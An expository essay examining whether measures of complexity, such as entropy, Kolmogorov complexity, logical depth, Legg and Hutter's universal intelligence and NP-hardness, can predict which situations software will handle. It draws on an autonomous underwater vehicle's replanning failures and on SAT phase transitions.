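# Why no standard measure of complexity tells us which situations software can handle

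## What a complexity measure would have to tell us

In discussions of software, people describe the situations a program has to act in as simple, like an empty country road, or complex, like a city street full of pedestrians, vehicles and signals. Engineers often say that a program copes with simple situations and fails in complex ones, but there is no agreed formula for complexity. Game theorists count the positions a game's rules allow. Data scientists look at how many features a dataset has and how thinly the examples are spread across them, and systems engineers look at the dependencies between components. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) reviewed these traditions in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, looking for an account of complexity that would hold for any subject, and found none.

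A team that wants to move a program from one setting to another would benefit from a number, computed beforehand, that shows whether the program will work there. Success in the first setting may be poor evidence. A 2017 survey of decision-making methods for self-driving cars, which Doctor and colleagues discuss, covered only highways and only eight manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or taking an exit. A method that does well on those eight may do badly in a city, and the survey leaves out even some problems that occur on highways, such as an obstacle in the road. A trustworthy number for each setting would let the team see how far apart the two are. The team otherwise has to guess, as does anyone who forecasts how AI will perform outside the laboratory.

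### A vehicle that kept replanning

Doctor and colleagues' main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle, a robot submarine that plans its own movements and tasks. Mark Wilson, James McMahon and David Aha, who described the planning software in 2014, developed it on a simulator and then moved it to the real vehicle.

Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, notes that a vehicle like this may be out of contact with its operators for weeks, and that sonar and most of its other sensors give limited information about waters that can hold fishing nets, mines, other vehicles and shifting currents. Because the vehicle has to manage alone, its software checks its own progress. The planner produces a list of actions and, for each action, the state of the world expected after it. As the plan runs, the software compares the sensor readings with that expected state. If the two differ, it looks for an explanation,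 forms a new goal in response, chooses which of its goals to pursue now, and sends that goal to the planner.

This worked in the simulator because every change in the readings corresponded to a real change in the simulated water. At sea, noise changes the readings even when nothing important has changed, so many different readings represent the same state. Software that treats every change in the readings as real finds a discrepancy nearly every time it checks, makes a new plan, and then finds another discrepancy. The vehicle can get stuck in this loop and stop, wander off its route, or lose contact. Doctor and colleagues write that the robot could effectively carry out only trivial tasks until its developers changed the software.

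The developers' remedy was to coarsen perception with what Doctor and colleagues call bounding boxes. In *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019) describe the technique as "bounded expectations". The ordinary test raises a discrepancy whenever the observed state *s* differs from the expected state *sᵢ*. The bounded test keeps an interval [*l*, *u*] for each numerical quantity and adjusts it for each step of the plan. If a leg of distance *d* should use *f*(*d*) of fuel, the interval for the fuel level becomes [*l* − *f*(*d*), *u* − *f*(*d*)] after that leg, and only a reading outside it counts as a discrepancy. Suppose the plan puts the vehicle at a depth of 20 metres and the gauge wavers by 10 centimetres either way. Exact comparison produces a discrepancy at almost every reading, while an interval from 19.5 to 20.5 metres produces none. But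 the bounded test also ignores a real change of 30 centimetres, so somebody has to choose a width that suits the vehicle and the work.

This account of the vehicle is second-hand, but Doctor works at the Navy research centre that employed Wilson and Aha, and the paper acknowledges Aha's comments. It describes what such a vehicle tends to do, without giving the number of runs or failures. It also reports that the vehicle operated successfully in open water after the change, but later work from the same group qualifies this somewhat. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) still called their at-sea tests preliminary, and the tests centred on one scenario, in which a vehicle on a survey unexpectedly detects a possibly hostile ship. Wilson and Aha (2021) wrote that their earlier planning model was not well suited to representing the complex, changing surroundings these vehicles meet. Intervals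 dealt with noisy readings, which are only one of the difficulties of operating at sea.

Still, the vehicle went from failing at nearly everything to working after the developers changed its software. The sea had not changed, so any number computed from it alone would have been the same before and after the repair.

### Situation, environment, task and system

To explain what went wrong with the vehicle, we have to distinguish several things that can all be called "complex". A *situation* is an environment and a task for a system to do in it. The *environment* is everything the system senses and acts on, including other agents and the way things change. The *system* is the software being judged, along with its tools and any surrounding program it runs with. If the software is an AI model, engineers call that surrounding program the harness. It feeds the model its inputs, manages its memory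 and carries out its actions. Doctor and colleagues use "domain" to mean roughly the environment and its tasks, and "agent" to mean the system.

The line between system and environment is usually easy to draw. For any one drone in a swarm, the other drones are part of the environment, as is a radar station that might detect it. The drone's own camera is part of the system, and so is the code that turns a raw depth reading into "at the planned depth", which is why the bounding boxes count as a change to the system.

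How much of the environment matters depends on the task. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a vehicle that detects unexpected mud. If the software compares the whole observed world with the whole expected world, the mud counts as a discrepancy and may trigger replanning. But if the mud is off the vehicle's route, the plan doesn't need to change, and the task is no harder even though the environment is more complicated.

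### Complexity and difficulty

Doctor and colleagues distinguish complexity, which describes a space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge a particular novelty poses within that space. They tie difficulty to novelty because their work is part of a programme on systems that meet things absent from their training, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Broader definitions are more useful for judging software in general. *Complexity* is a property of the situation, such as how many parts or possibilities it has, and *difficulty* is how likely a given system or group of systems is to fail at a task.

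Doctor and colleagues' best illustration compares a game of chess with a self-driving car. Chess has a small environment, with a board of 64 squares, a few kinds of piece and fixed rules. The car is in the real world, among what may be thousands of distinct objects and other agents. It could even be in the busy city at night that they use as their example of high complexity, with cyclists, crossings and children playing. But if the car only has to move forward one metre, nearly all of that complexity becomes irrelevant, and the task is trivial if the car has a command for it. Beating a strong opponent at chess takes far more computation and strategy, and Doctor and colleagues expect attempts to succeed less often.

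The illustration holds up, with two reservations. First, it depends on a very minimal description of the task. If the car has to move forward one metre *without touching anyone*, the child at the kerb and much of the rest of the street matter again. The definition of failure therefore helps determine how much of the environment is relevant to the result. Second, Doctor and colleagues do not specify which system their success rate applies to. A good modern chess program beats almost every human opponent, so the same game may be no harder for that program than the metre of road is for the car.

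A maze shows the same gap on a smaller scale. If the number of paths rises from two to ten and only one leads to the exit, the success rate of a system that picks at random falls from one in two to one in ten. If every path leads to the exit, the system always succeeds, whether there are two paths or ten. Doctor and colleagues add a boulder to the maze, which makes the environment more complex because it now contains one more kind of object. If the boulder blocks a wrong path, the maze gets easier.

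### The part that depends on the system

Doctor and colleagues respond to cases like these by dividing complexity into two parts. *Intrinsic complexity* exists without any action by the system, and covers the environment and the set of routes by which the task could be completed. *Extrinsic complexity* depends on the system's body and sensors, what it knows, the goals it may pursue, the plans it can generate and how well it performs. A rock in the path makes no difference to a bulldozer robot but a large difference to a robot vacuum cleaner, even though it adds the same intrinsic complexity in both cases. They argue that looking at either part alone gives a skewed result.

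That seems right, but the division between intrinsic and extrinsic complexity is not clean, and the leading example, the underwater vehicle, involves both. Their conclusion attributes the vehicle's trouble to the greater size of the real environment and the greater variety of readings that could stand for a single state, and it places both under intrinsic complexity. But a reading depends on the sensor that takes it, and they list the vehicle's sensors among its physical skills, which are extrinsic. A better depth gauge would have reduced the variety without any change in the water.

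A more serious problem is that their extrinsic part includes the system's performance, meaning the score it gets when it acts. Recording the score is reasonable, but a team can't use the measure to predict the score, because it would need the score to compute the measure. A team can in principle work out intrinsic complexity in advance, but that measure leaves out the difference between the bulldozer and the vacuum cleaner.

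### Five requirements

A complexity measure would have to meet five requirements to show which situations software can handle, and we judge each candidate below against them.

1. It applies to any situation. Teams most need a number in settings where they have no experience, and a measure defined only for board games or only for roads is missing exactly there.
2. People can compute it beforehand. A figure that becomes available only once the vehicle has drifted off course comes too late to keep the vehicle in harbour.
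3. It compares across domains. If a 7 for a harbour survey and a 7 for a hospital ward mean different things, a team cannot use its record in one to judge its chances in the other.
4. It rises with failure. Otherwise the number may describe the situation perfectly well and still have no bearing on whether to deploy.
5. It comes with a statement of the systems for which it holds. The rock, the chess program and the repaired submarine all show that a change of system can turn failure into success while the situation stays the same.

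Some of these requirements are easy to meet. Aha gives a table that sorts environments into simple and complex along seven dimensions, including whether the system can observe everything, whether the environment changes while the system deliberates, whether actions have certain outcomes, and whether there is more than one agent. Anyone can fill in such a table in advance for almost any setting. But each entry is only "simple" or "complex", so two environments that are complex in every row get the same rating however much they differ. Chess is simple in most rows, since the whole board is visible and every move has a certain result, while the city street is complex in nearly all of them. A team that used the table to predict failure would worry about the one-metre drive and not about the chess match. Aha's purpose, though, is to show where agents that choose their own goals are worth having,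 and the table works well enough for that.

Candidate measures are most likely to miss the fourth requirement. Doctor and colleagues tested a learning system on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. Much stronger gravity cut the system's average performance by about half, but the complexity scores they computed for the two versions of the task stayed close together. They also list the general link between complexity and difficulty as an open question, including whether tasks in a more complex domain will always be harder or only harder on average. A link that holds on average would be enough for most purposes. A team deciding whether to launch can use such a measure as long as it knows how large the exceptions are.

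The word "failure" is also somewhat ambiguous. Mullins (2019), writing about tests of underwater vehicles, gives the example of a vehicle that returns home without completing its mission. Sometimes that is a malfunction and sometimes it is the sensible choice, and a human engineer has to decide which. We can't tell whether a measure rises with failure until someone has defined failure, and two engineers who define it differently could reach different conclusions about the same measure.

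Perhaps no single number can meet all five requirements. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023), from an earlier version of the project, proposed expressing complexity as one final value. The later paper argues that combining many things into one number loses information, so no one measure should be expected to fit every case, and it offers several to choose from according to context. This is sensible, but it makes the third requirement harder to meet. If one team picks a measure that suits submarines and another picks one that suits hospital wards, their numbers can't be compared. A measure that met only the second, fourth and fifth requirements, and only within one domain, would still be worth having. The submarine's developers, for example, could have used one before they put it in the water.

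## Complexity as the length of a description

A city street takes more words to describe than an empty country road, so the length of a description is a natural first candidate for a measure of complexity. It works for anything that someone can write down as a string of symbols, such as a map, a rulebook or a recording from a vehicle's camera, so it comes closer than most measures to meeting the first requirement, that a measure should apply to any situation.

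### Entropy

The oldest version comes from Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, who worked out in the 1940s how far a message could shrink without losing anything. If a source produces each outcome *x* with probability *P*(*x*), its *entropy* is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. No code can record a long run of tosses exactly in fewer bits per toss, on average, than the entropy. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, treat entropy as a measure of disorder, and note that for an election it would quantify how hard the result is to predict.

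When the task is to guess the next toss, entropy does rise with the failure rate. A system can be right half the time with the fair coin, nine times in ten with the biased one and always with the two-headed one. Anyone who knows the probabilities can also compute the entropy in advance. Doctor and colleagues include a normalised entropy among their measures.

Entropy depends on where the probabilities come from. If the eight symbols 10010010 repeat over and over, an observer who only counts ones and zeros finds three ones in every eight symbols and calculates an entropy of 0.95 bits per symbol, almost as high as the fair coin's. An observer who looks back over the previous eight symbols can predict the next one with certainty and calculates an entropy of 0. Both apply the formula correctly to the same string, but they use different models of the source.

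### The shortest program

*Kolmogorov complexity* does without probabilities. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it separately in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops:

*K*ₗ(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *p* is a program in language *L* that outputs *x* and stops }

Here |*p*| is the length of the program, usually in bits, and *L* has to be a universal language, one that can express any computation, as ordinary programming languages can. Shalizi (2010), in *Quantitative Complexity Measures*, points out that the value can never be much more than the length of *x*, because a program can always contain *x* and an instruction to print it. If no shorter program exists, *x* is *incompressible*.

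The value depends on the language, but only up to a point. Suppose somebody has the shortest Python program for *x* and wants a program in C. They can write a Python interpreter in C and put it in front of the Python program. The C version is then longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*. An interpreter in the other direction works the same way, so for any two universal languages *L* and *M* there is a constant *c* such that

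|*K*ₗ(*x*) − *K*ₘ(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*.

This is the *invariance theorem*, and it is more useful for large objects than for small ones. Suppose the constant is 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. If a string's shortest program is a billion bits long, changing the language alters that length by at most 0.01 per cent. But if the shortest program is 500 bits long in one language, the theorem allows it to be up to 100,500 bits long in another, so changing the language can easily reverse which of two short strings is more complex.

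Shalizi shows this by choosing an arbitrary string and defining a new language in which the single symbol "!" outputs that string, while every program that doesn't begin with "!" works as before. That string then has a complexity of one symbol. He adds that the trick doesn't keep working, because it lengthens the descriptions of other strings, and large patternless strings have long descriptions in every language. He therefore concludes that the choice of language doesn't matter, which is right for the long strings that interest him. However, a team comparing two board games has rulebooks of only a few thousand bits each, far below the constant.

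### Why no program can compute it

Kolmogorov complexity also fails the second requirement, that people can compute the measure beforehand. Suppose somebody had a program *U* that took any string and returned its Kolmogorov complexity. They could use it to build another program, *V*, that does the following:

1. go through all strings in order, shortest first, and alphabetically where the lengths are equal;
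2. use *U* to find the complexity of each one;
3. stop at the first string whose complexity is greater than *n*, and output it.

Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer. *V* consists of *U*, a few lines of instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. If *U* and the instructions come to 100,000 bits and *n* is a million, *V* is about 100,020 bits long. But *V* outputs a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so *U* cannot exist.

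An ordinary file compressor still gives an upper bound, since the compressed file and the decompressor together make a program that outputs the original. Wiesner and Ladyman describe the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a standard compression method, as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, while Shalizi denies that gzip, a common compressor, approximates it at all. Shalizi has the stronger argument, because nobody can tell how far the bound is from the true value. Failing to compress a string doesn't show that it has no shorter description.

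### Three strings

Three strings, each a million binary digits long, illustrate what these measures capture. One is 10010010 repeated 125,000 times, another is the first million binary digits of pi, and the last is a record of a million tosses of a fair coin. The table also includes three further measures, explained after it.

| Measure | 10010010 repeated | Digits of pi | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
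| Entropy per symbol, from the statistics of long blocks | 0 | about 1 bit | about 1 bit |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 25 bits plus a short instruction to repeat, or less | a short program for pi plus about 20 bits, or less | almost certainly close to 1,000,000 bits |
| Logical depth | low | higher | low |
| Effective complexity | low | low | near 0 |
| Statistical complexity | 3 bits | 0, if estimated from the digits alone | 0 |

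The repeated string needs 8 bits for the pattern and about 17 for the number of repetitions. The program for pi needs about 20 bits to state how many digits to produce. For the coin flips, Shalizi gives a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but at most 2ᵏ programs of *k* bits, so short programs can produce only a tiny share of the strings. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings can be shortened by even 20 bits. A particular run of tosses might be one of the exceptions, but this is very unlikely.

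Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity differ for the digits of pi, a puzzle that Feldman (2006) poses in *Some Thoughts on Complexity Measures*. Pi looks as random as coin flips to an observer who counts how often each short block of digits occurs. Yet a program of perhaps a few thousand bits produces every digit exactly. A file compressor also fails to detect the pattern and needs about a million bits to store a million digits, hundreds of times the length of the program. Feldman takes the puzzle as a sign that both randomness and complexity depend on the observer's model, and he doubts that anyone will ever find a wholly objective measure.

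Both measures give the coin flips the highest score or tie them for it, which bothered people who wanted to measure complexity in the everyday sense. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, an interview with the physicist Seth Lloyd, the host uses television static as an example. A screen of a thousand by a thousand random black or white dots takes about a million bits to describe, and no program can shorten that description. Lloyd agrees that nobody would intuitively call a random string complex. In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers therefore looked for measures that would be low for both repetition and pure noise.

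### Depth, regularities and memory

Charles Bennett, a computer scientist, proposed counting time as well as length. The *logical depth* of a string is the running time of a program that is close to the shortest:

*D*ₛ(*x*) = min { *T*(*p*) : *p* outputs *x* and |*p*| − *K*(*x*) ≤ *s* }

where *T*(*p*) is the running time of *p*, and *s* is the number of extra bits the program may have. The repeated pattern and the coin flips are shallow, because their shortest programs do little except print. Pi is deeper, because a short program has to calculate its digits. Wiesner and Ladyman give the example of a protein. A program that lists the position of every part of the molecule is long and quick, while one that derives the structure from quantum mechanics is short and very slow. Bennett's thought was that the short program is the more plausible account of how the object came about, and that its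 running time reflects the length of that history.

The observer has to choose *s*, and the choice can completely change the depth. The shortest programs people have written for pi tend to be slow, and faster methods need longer programs. With a small *s*, only slow programs qualify and pi is deep. With a few thousand more bits, the faster methods qualify and the depth falls. If *s* is near a million, a program that prints the digits qualifies too, and pi is as shallow as the coin flips. The definition also contains *K*(*x*), so nobody can compute depth in general.

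Gell-Mann and Lloyd instead tried to separate the regular features of an object from the random ones. Their *effective complexity* is the length of a highly compressed description of the regularities alone. The observer finds a set *E* of strings that share the regularities of a string *x*, with *x* as a typical member, and the effective complexity of *x* is *K*(*E*). For the coin flips, *E* is the set of all strings of a million bits, which takes one line to describe. In the interview, Lloyd gives the example of the air in a room. Describing every molecule's motion would take an enormous number of bits, but he estimates that describing the regularities, such as the mix of gases, the temperature, the pressure and the chemical reactions, would take no more than around a hundred thousand.

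This measure requires the observer to decide what counts as a regularity, and according to Wiesner and Ladyman, its inventors called it subjective for that reason. The developers of the underwater vehicle made such a choice when they set the width of their intervals. Someone studying waves might want the small changes that the developers discarded.

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced *statistical complexity* in 1989. It starts from a sequence of measurements and puts two past histories in the same group if they lead to the same probabilities for what comes next. Each group is called a causal state, although Wiesner and Ladyman find the name unfortunate because the method establishes nothing about causes. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states:

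*C* = −Σ *P*(*s*) log₂ *P*(*s*)

where *P*(*s*) is now the share of the time the source spends in causal state *s*. The result is the amount of memory, in bits, that an ideal predictor needs. With the coin, every history leads to the same prediction, so there is one state and the predictor needs no memory. With the repeated pattern the predictor has to know which of eight positions it has reached, and eight equally common states give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A predictor that sees only the statistics of pi's digits treats them like coin flips, hence the 0 in the table.

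Researchers can estimate statistical complexity from data, unlike logical depth and effective complexity, and have done so for protein shapes and atmospheric turbulence. The observer still chooses how to turn the world into a sequence of symbols, and the method assumes that the source's statistics stay the same over time, which is doubtful for a harbour or a street. The measure also gives high scores to things few people would call complex. A sequence that repeats exactly every 1,024 steps scores 10 bits, more than three times as much as the eight-symbol pattern. Wiesner and Ladyman show that, for a given number of causal states, a perfectly periodic sequence scores highest and random errors lower the score, although Crutchfield described complex processes as lying between pure chance and simple repetition. They conclude that statistical complexity measures order, and say the same of effective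 complexity.

### Dozens of measures

Lloyd began collecting measures of complexity in the late 1980s and gave a talk on 31 of them. His 2001 list, *Measures of Complexity*, has over forty, and he called it non-exhaustive. He sorted them by three questions: how hard the thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity belong to the first group, logical depth to the second, and measures of the structure in a process, such as statistical complexity, to the third. Lloyd thought the list was long because researchers in many fields had been asking the same few questions and adapting the answers to their own material, not because they were confused.

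That is a fair account of how the list grew, but it doesn't help much in comparing complexity across domains. Lloyd says in the interview that nearly every field has measures that work well for it, but that it is hard to apply a count of a computer's logical operations to a bacterium's metabolism. He isn't even sure we should want a single number for the bacterium.

In 1988 the physicist Rolf Landauer praised *thermodynamic depth*, a new measure by Lloyd and Heinz Pagels, as one of the "remarkably few" complexity measures that were not "conspicuously vacuous". People sometimes cite him as having dismissed complexity measures with that phrase, but Shalizi's online notebook *Complexity Measures* (1999) quotes the full sentence. Thermodynamic depth is roughly the entropy of all the histories that could have led to an object's present state. It did not hold up well either. Lloyd and Pagels gave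 no general rule for choosing the states that make up a history, and Crutchfield and Shalizi later showed that the rate at which the depth grows is itself an entropy rate. Wiesner and Ladyman conclude that the measure captures disorder instead of history, as was intended.

In his notebook, Shalizi makes a more useful complaint than vacuity. He writes that new measures appear every few months, that most are impossible to compute for anything of interest, and that they are almost never related to any other variable. If he is right about the last point, hardly anyone has tried to show that these measures meet the fourth requirement. Shalizi is not neutral, since he helped develop the theory behind statistical complexity and openly favours it, but his complaint fits the measures above, because their inventors argued mostly over which objects should score high.

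Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, argues that such arguments cannot be settled. Biologists can test a definition of life against things everyone agrees are alive, but complexity has no such agreed set. Most people would call a cat more complex than a screwdriver, but they stop agreeing when the comparisons are subtler. Any criterion for choosing the right measure would already contain some idea of what complexity is, and that idea would need its own criterion, and so on without end. Chu advises leaving complexity as an informal notion and measuring well-defined things related to it, such as the number of functional parts in an organism.

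The endless regress argument seems too strong, because it would apply equally to temperature, and physicists agreed on temperature because it appears in laws that predict other things. Still, Chu was right that there was no consensus, and the later history of statistical complexity supports this. Wiesner and Ladyman had once argued that statistical complexity best captures the order complex systems produce, partly because a good measure should not give its highest score to random data. By 2019 they held that complexity is a collection of features, including disorder, feedback and memory, and that any measure captures at most one aspect.

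A team that wants to predict failures does not have to wait for this dispute to end. Chu allows in a footnote that a poorly understood quantity could still be useful if its values correlated with events of practical importance. Software failures are such events, so description length could be useful to the team if longer descriptions correlated with more failures.

### Short rules and hard games

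The rules of Go fit on a page. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with rules for capturing, scoring and preventing repeated positions. Yet programs played Go badly for decades, and none beat a professional in an even game on the full board until DeepMind's AlphaGo did in 2015. The shortness of the rules did not indicate this difficulty, and because the rules stayed just as short, their length could not have shown that the difficulty was about to fall.

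The strategy for perfect play has a short description, just as the rules do. A program can try every legal continuation to the end of the game and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. That takes a page of code, so perfect play has low Kolmogorov complexity, although no computer could finish the calculation. Logical depth does better here, but only because it counts running time, which is an amount of computation and not the length of a description.

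Noise shows the opposite failure, where the description is long but the situation is easy to handle. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a room where a television is showing static. At 25 frames a second, a screen of a million random dots adds 25 million bits to the description every second, and the robot can ignore all of them. Static matters only if the task involves it. If the robot had to store the picture exactly, the length of the shortest description would be the right measure, because it is the least memory that could hold the picture.

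As a smaller example, suppose a locked door has a keypad that opens to a random 20-digit code. The code adds only about 66 bits to the description of the room, but a system that doesn't know it has almost no chance of getting in. If someone tapes a note with the code beside the door, the description gets slightly longer, but any system that can read gets in at once. The note gives the system access to the code, which a description of the whole room contains either way.

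Shalizi distinguishes the length of a description, measured in bits, from the number of samples needed to learn a model and the number of operations needed to run one. He calls the three "pretty much" orthogonal, meaning a high value on one implies little about the others. Go has short rules but needs a great deal of computation. Static requires a long description, but its statistics are easy to learn. So description length is unlikely to meet the fourth requirement except in tasks that consist of storing, sending or reproducing something exactly.

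### Weighting environments by their simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity nevertheless has a central place in the best-known attempt to define machine intelligence by a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score a system, which they call an agent, by how well it does across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

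Here *π* is the system, *μ* is an environment that gives rewards, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the system's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A system that does well only in a few elaborate environments should not count as generally intelligent.

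An environment's weight depends on the length of its description rather than its difficulty, so the formula does not assume that simple environments are easy. Go gets far more weight than a room with a particular picture of static on the wall, however hard Go may be. The difficulty affects only *V*, the system's results. Legg and Hutter need a fair way to decide how much each environment should count, and they use Kolmogorov complexity for that.

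Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the ranking of systems under Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine, which acts as the programming language for descriptions. For strings, the invariance theorem guarantees that changing the machine changes the description length by at most a constant. But Legg and Hutter's formula weights each environment *μ* by 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), which puts the constant in an exponent. If two machines differ by *c* bits on some environment, its weight differs by a factor of 2ᶜ, which is about a million for 20 bits. If one system does well only in environment A and another only in environment B, the first scores about a million times higher on a machine where A takes 10 bits and B takes 30, and the ranking reverses on a machine where those lengths are swapped.

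Their proof works much like Shalizi's "!" trick. They choose a machine that gives a very short program to an environment that permanently cuts off all reward once an agent departs from one particular way of behaving. That environment then dominates the sum. They can therefore bring the score of any computable way of behaving as close as they like to the maximum. They can also push the score of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that is optimal for one reference machine, close to the minimum on another. These machines are contrived, and a natural choice might give sensible rankings. But Leike and Hutter know of no principle for identifying the natural machines, and they conclude that scores on the formula are entirely subjective.

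François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took a different route in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence unless one also knows how much training and built-in knowledge went into it. One part of his proposal, *generalization difficulty*, concerns the distance between what a system has practised and what it then has to do:

*GD* = *K*(solution | training solution) / *K*(solution)

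The solution is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the task. The training solution is the shortest program that does best on the training examples. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when given the training solution. The ratio is near 0 if the training solution already handles the task, and near 1 if it doesn't help.

This is closer to what a team moving software from one setting to another needs, because it depends on the training as well as the task. But the numerator and denominator are both Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can compute it, and Chollet gave no values for the puzzles in ARC, the test he published in the same paper. It also measures the length of whatever is missing, which may have little to do with how badly the system fails without it. At sea, the underwater vehicle's software lacked an interval around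 each expected reading. That is a short addition compared with the rest of the planning software, so the ratio would have been close to 0 even though the vehicle could carry out only trivial tasks.

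## Complexity as the amount of computation needed

The rules of Go and a program for perfect play each fit on a page, but no computer could finish running that program. The amount of computation a problem needs is therefore another candidate measure of complexity, and computer scientists have a well-developed theory of it.

### Growth in the worst case

The theory starts from *time complexity*, the number of steps an algorithm takes as its input gets larger. If *A* is an algorithm and |*x*| is the size of an input *x*, then

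*T*(*n*) = max { steps *A* takes on *x* : |*x*| = *n* }

so *T*(*n*) describes the slowest input of each size. Comparing every pair among *n* numbers takes about *n*²/2 steps, while trying every way of answering *n* yes-or-no questions takes 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, a computer needs about 5 microseconds for all the pairs among 100 numbers, but about 40 trillion years for all the answers to 100 questions.

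A problem is in the class *P* if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means *T*(*n*) grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For instance, a completed sudoku is quick to check, however long it took to fill in. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved or disproved that every problem in NP is also in P, but most researchers expect it to be false.

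A problem is *NP-hard* if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. If it is also in NP, it is *NP-complete*. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability, the problem of meeting many logical conditions at once, is NP-complete, and researchers have since shown the same for thousands of other problems, from timetabling to circuit layout. These translations come closer to the third requirement, comparison across domains, than anything based on description length, because they show that timetabling and circuit layout are equally hard in the sense that a fast algorithm for either would give one for the other.

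That sense is narrow, though, because the classes apply to families of problems with no upper limit on size. A single instance always has a fast algorithm, one that prints the stored answer, so chess on the ordinary board takes constant time in the theory's terms. A result about the worst case also doesn't show how common the worst case is. Suppose an underwater vehicle has to visit ten survey points by the shortest route. This is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, but ten points allow only about 3.6 million orders, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. The vehicle that kept replanning at sea was in trouble because of noisy readings, which don't affect the class of its planning problem.

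### Easy and hard formulas

Satisfiability shows how much instances of one problem can differ in the computation they need. In *3-SAT*, a standard version, a formula has *n* true-or-false variables and *m* three-part conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition or show that none exist. To make a random formula, researchers pick three variables at random for each condition, then toss a coin for each variable to decide whether it appears as "true" or "false" in that condition.

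Each condition rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so random values meet it with probability 7/8. The average number of solutions is therefore 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ for n variables and m conditions. With 100 variables and 200 conditions, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸, and a program that sets the variables one by one seldom has to undo a choice. With 600 conditions, the average is about 0.00002, so there is almost certainly no solution. The program can usually show this fairly quickly too, because it runs into a contradiction after setting a few variables.

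The hard formulas are in between, around 4.27 conditions per variable, where large random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Near this ratio, a program can set many variables before it finds that an early choice was wrong. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque showed in 1992 that a standard search program does the most work near this point. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak at about 4.26.

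All these formulas belong to the same NP-complete problem and can have the same number of variables, so neither fact distinguishes the easy ones from the hard ones. The number of conditions doesn't either, because a formula with a ratio of 8 has nearly twice as many as one at the peak and is much easier to solve. The ratio does predict how long a search program will take, and anyone can calculate it beforehand.

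But the ratio works only for random formulas. Chip designers use satisfiability programs to check circuits, and their formulas can have a million variables or more. Good programs often solve these within minutes, yet the same programs can fail on a random formula near the peak with fewer than a thousand variables. Circuit formulas are easier because their variables fall into loosely connected groups, and the values of many follow from those of a few. Modern programs record the reason for each dead end as a new condition, and in a formula with this structure one such condition can rule out a huge part of the search. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Selman introduced the term *backdoor* for a set of variables that, once set correctly, leaves an easy problem. They found backdoors of a dozen or so variables in practical formulas with thousands of variables.

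This explanation is incomplete, since no known measure of structure reliably predicts running time, and finding a small backdoor can be hard. Researchers have predicted running time more successfully by fitting statistical models to a particular program's past running times, using dozens of features that are quick to calculate from the formula. These predictions can be accurate enough to use for choosing which program to run. They hold for that program and for formulas like those in the data, so they meet the second, fourth and fifth requirements within one domain.

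### Problems thought to need general intelligence

Complexity theory can't classify a problem without an exact statement, and many of the tasks people want AI to do lack one. AI researchers nonetheless call some of these tasks *AI-complete*, a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with NP-complete for problems that seem to require a computer as intelligent as a person. The term was in use by 1987, and the usual examples include computer vision, understanding and translating language, driving, and dealing with unexpected events in any real task.

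The analogy with NP-complete problems isn't supported by similar proofs. Cook and his successors proved that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the rest, but nobody has shown how to turn a program that translates novels into one that drives. In 2007 Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir proposed a formal version of the analogy, in which a computer can hand part of the work to a person. They count the two shares separately, which measures how much human help a method needs. But they assume the person can do their share, so the theory doesn't explain why that share is hard for software.

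By 2026, software can do much of what is on the list well enough to be useful. Translation programs handle everyday text in dozens of languages, AI models answer questions about photographs, and robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in several cities, within areas and conditions that their operators choose. If the problems were equivalent in the way NP-complete problems are, solving one should have solved the others. But useful translation arrived years before driverless taxis, and the two came from separate systems.

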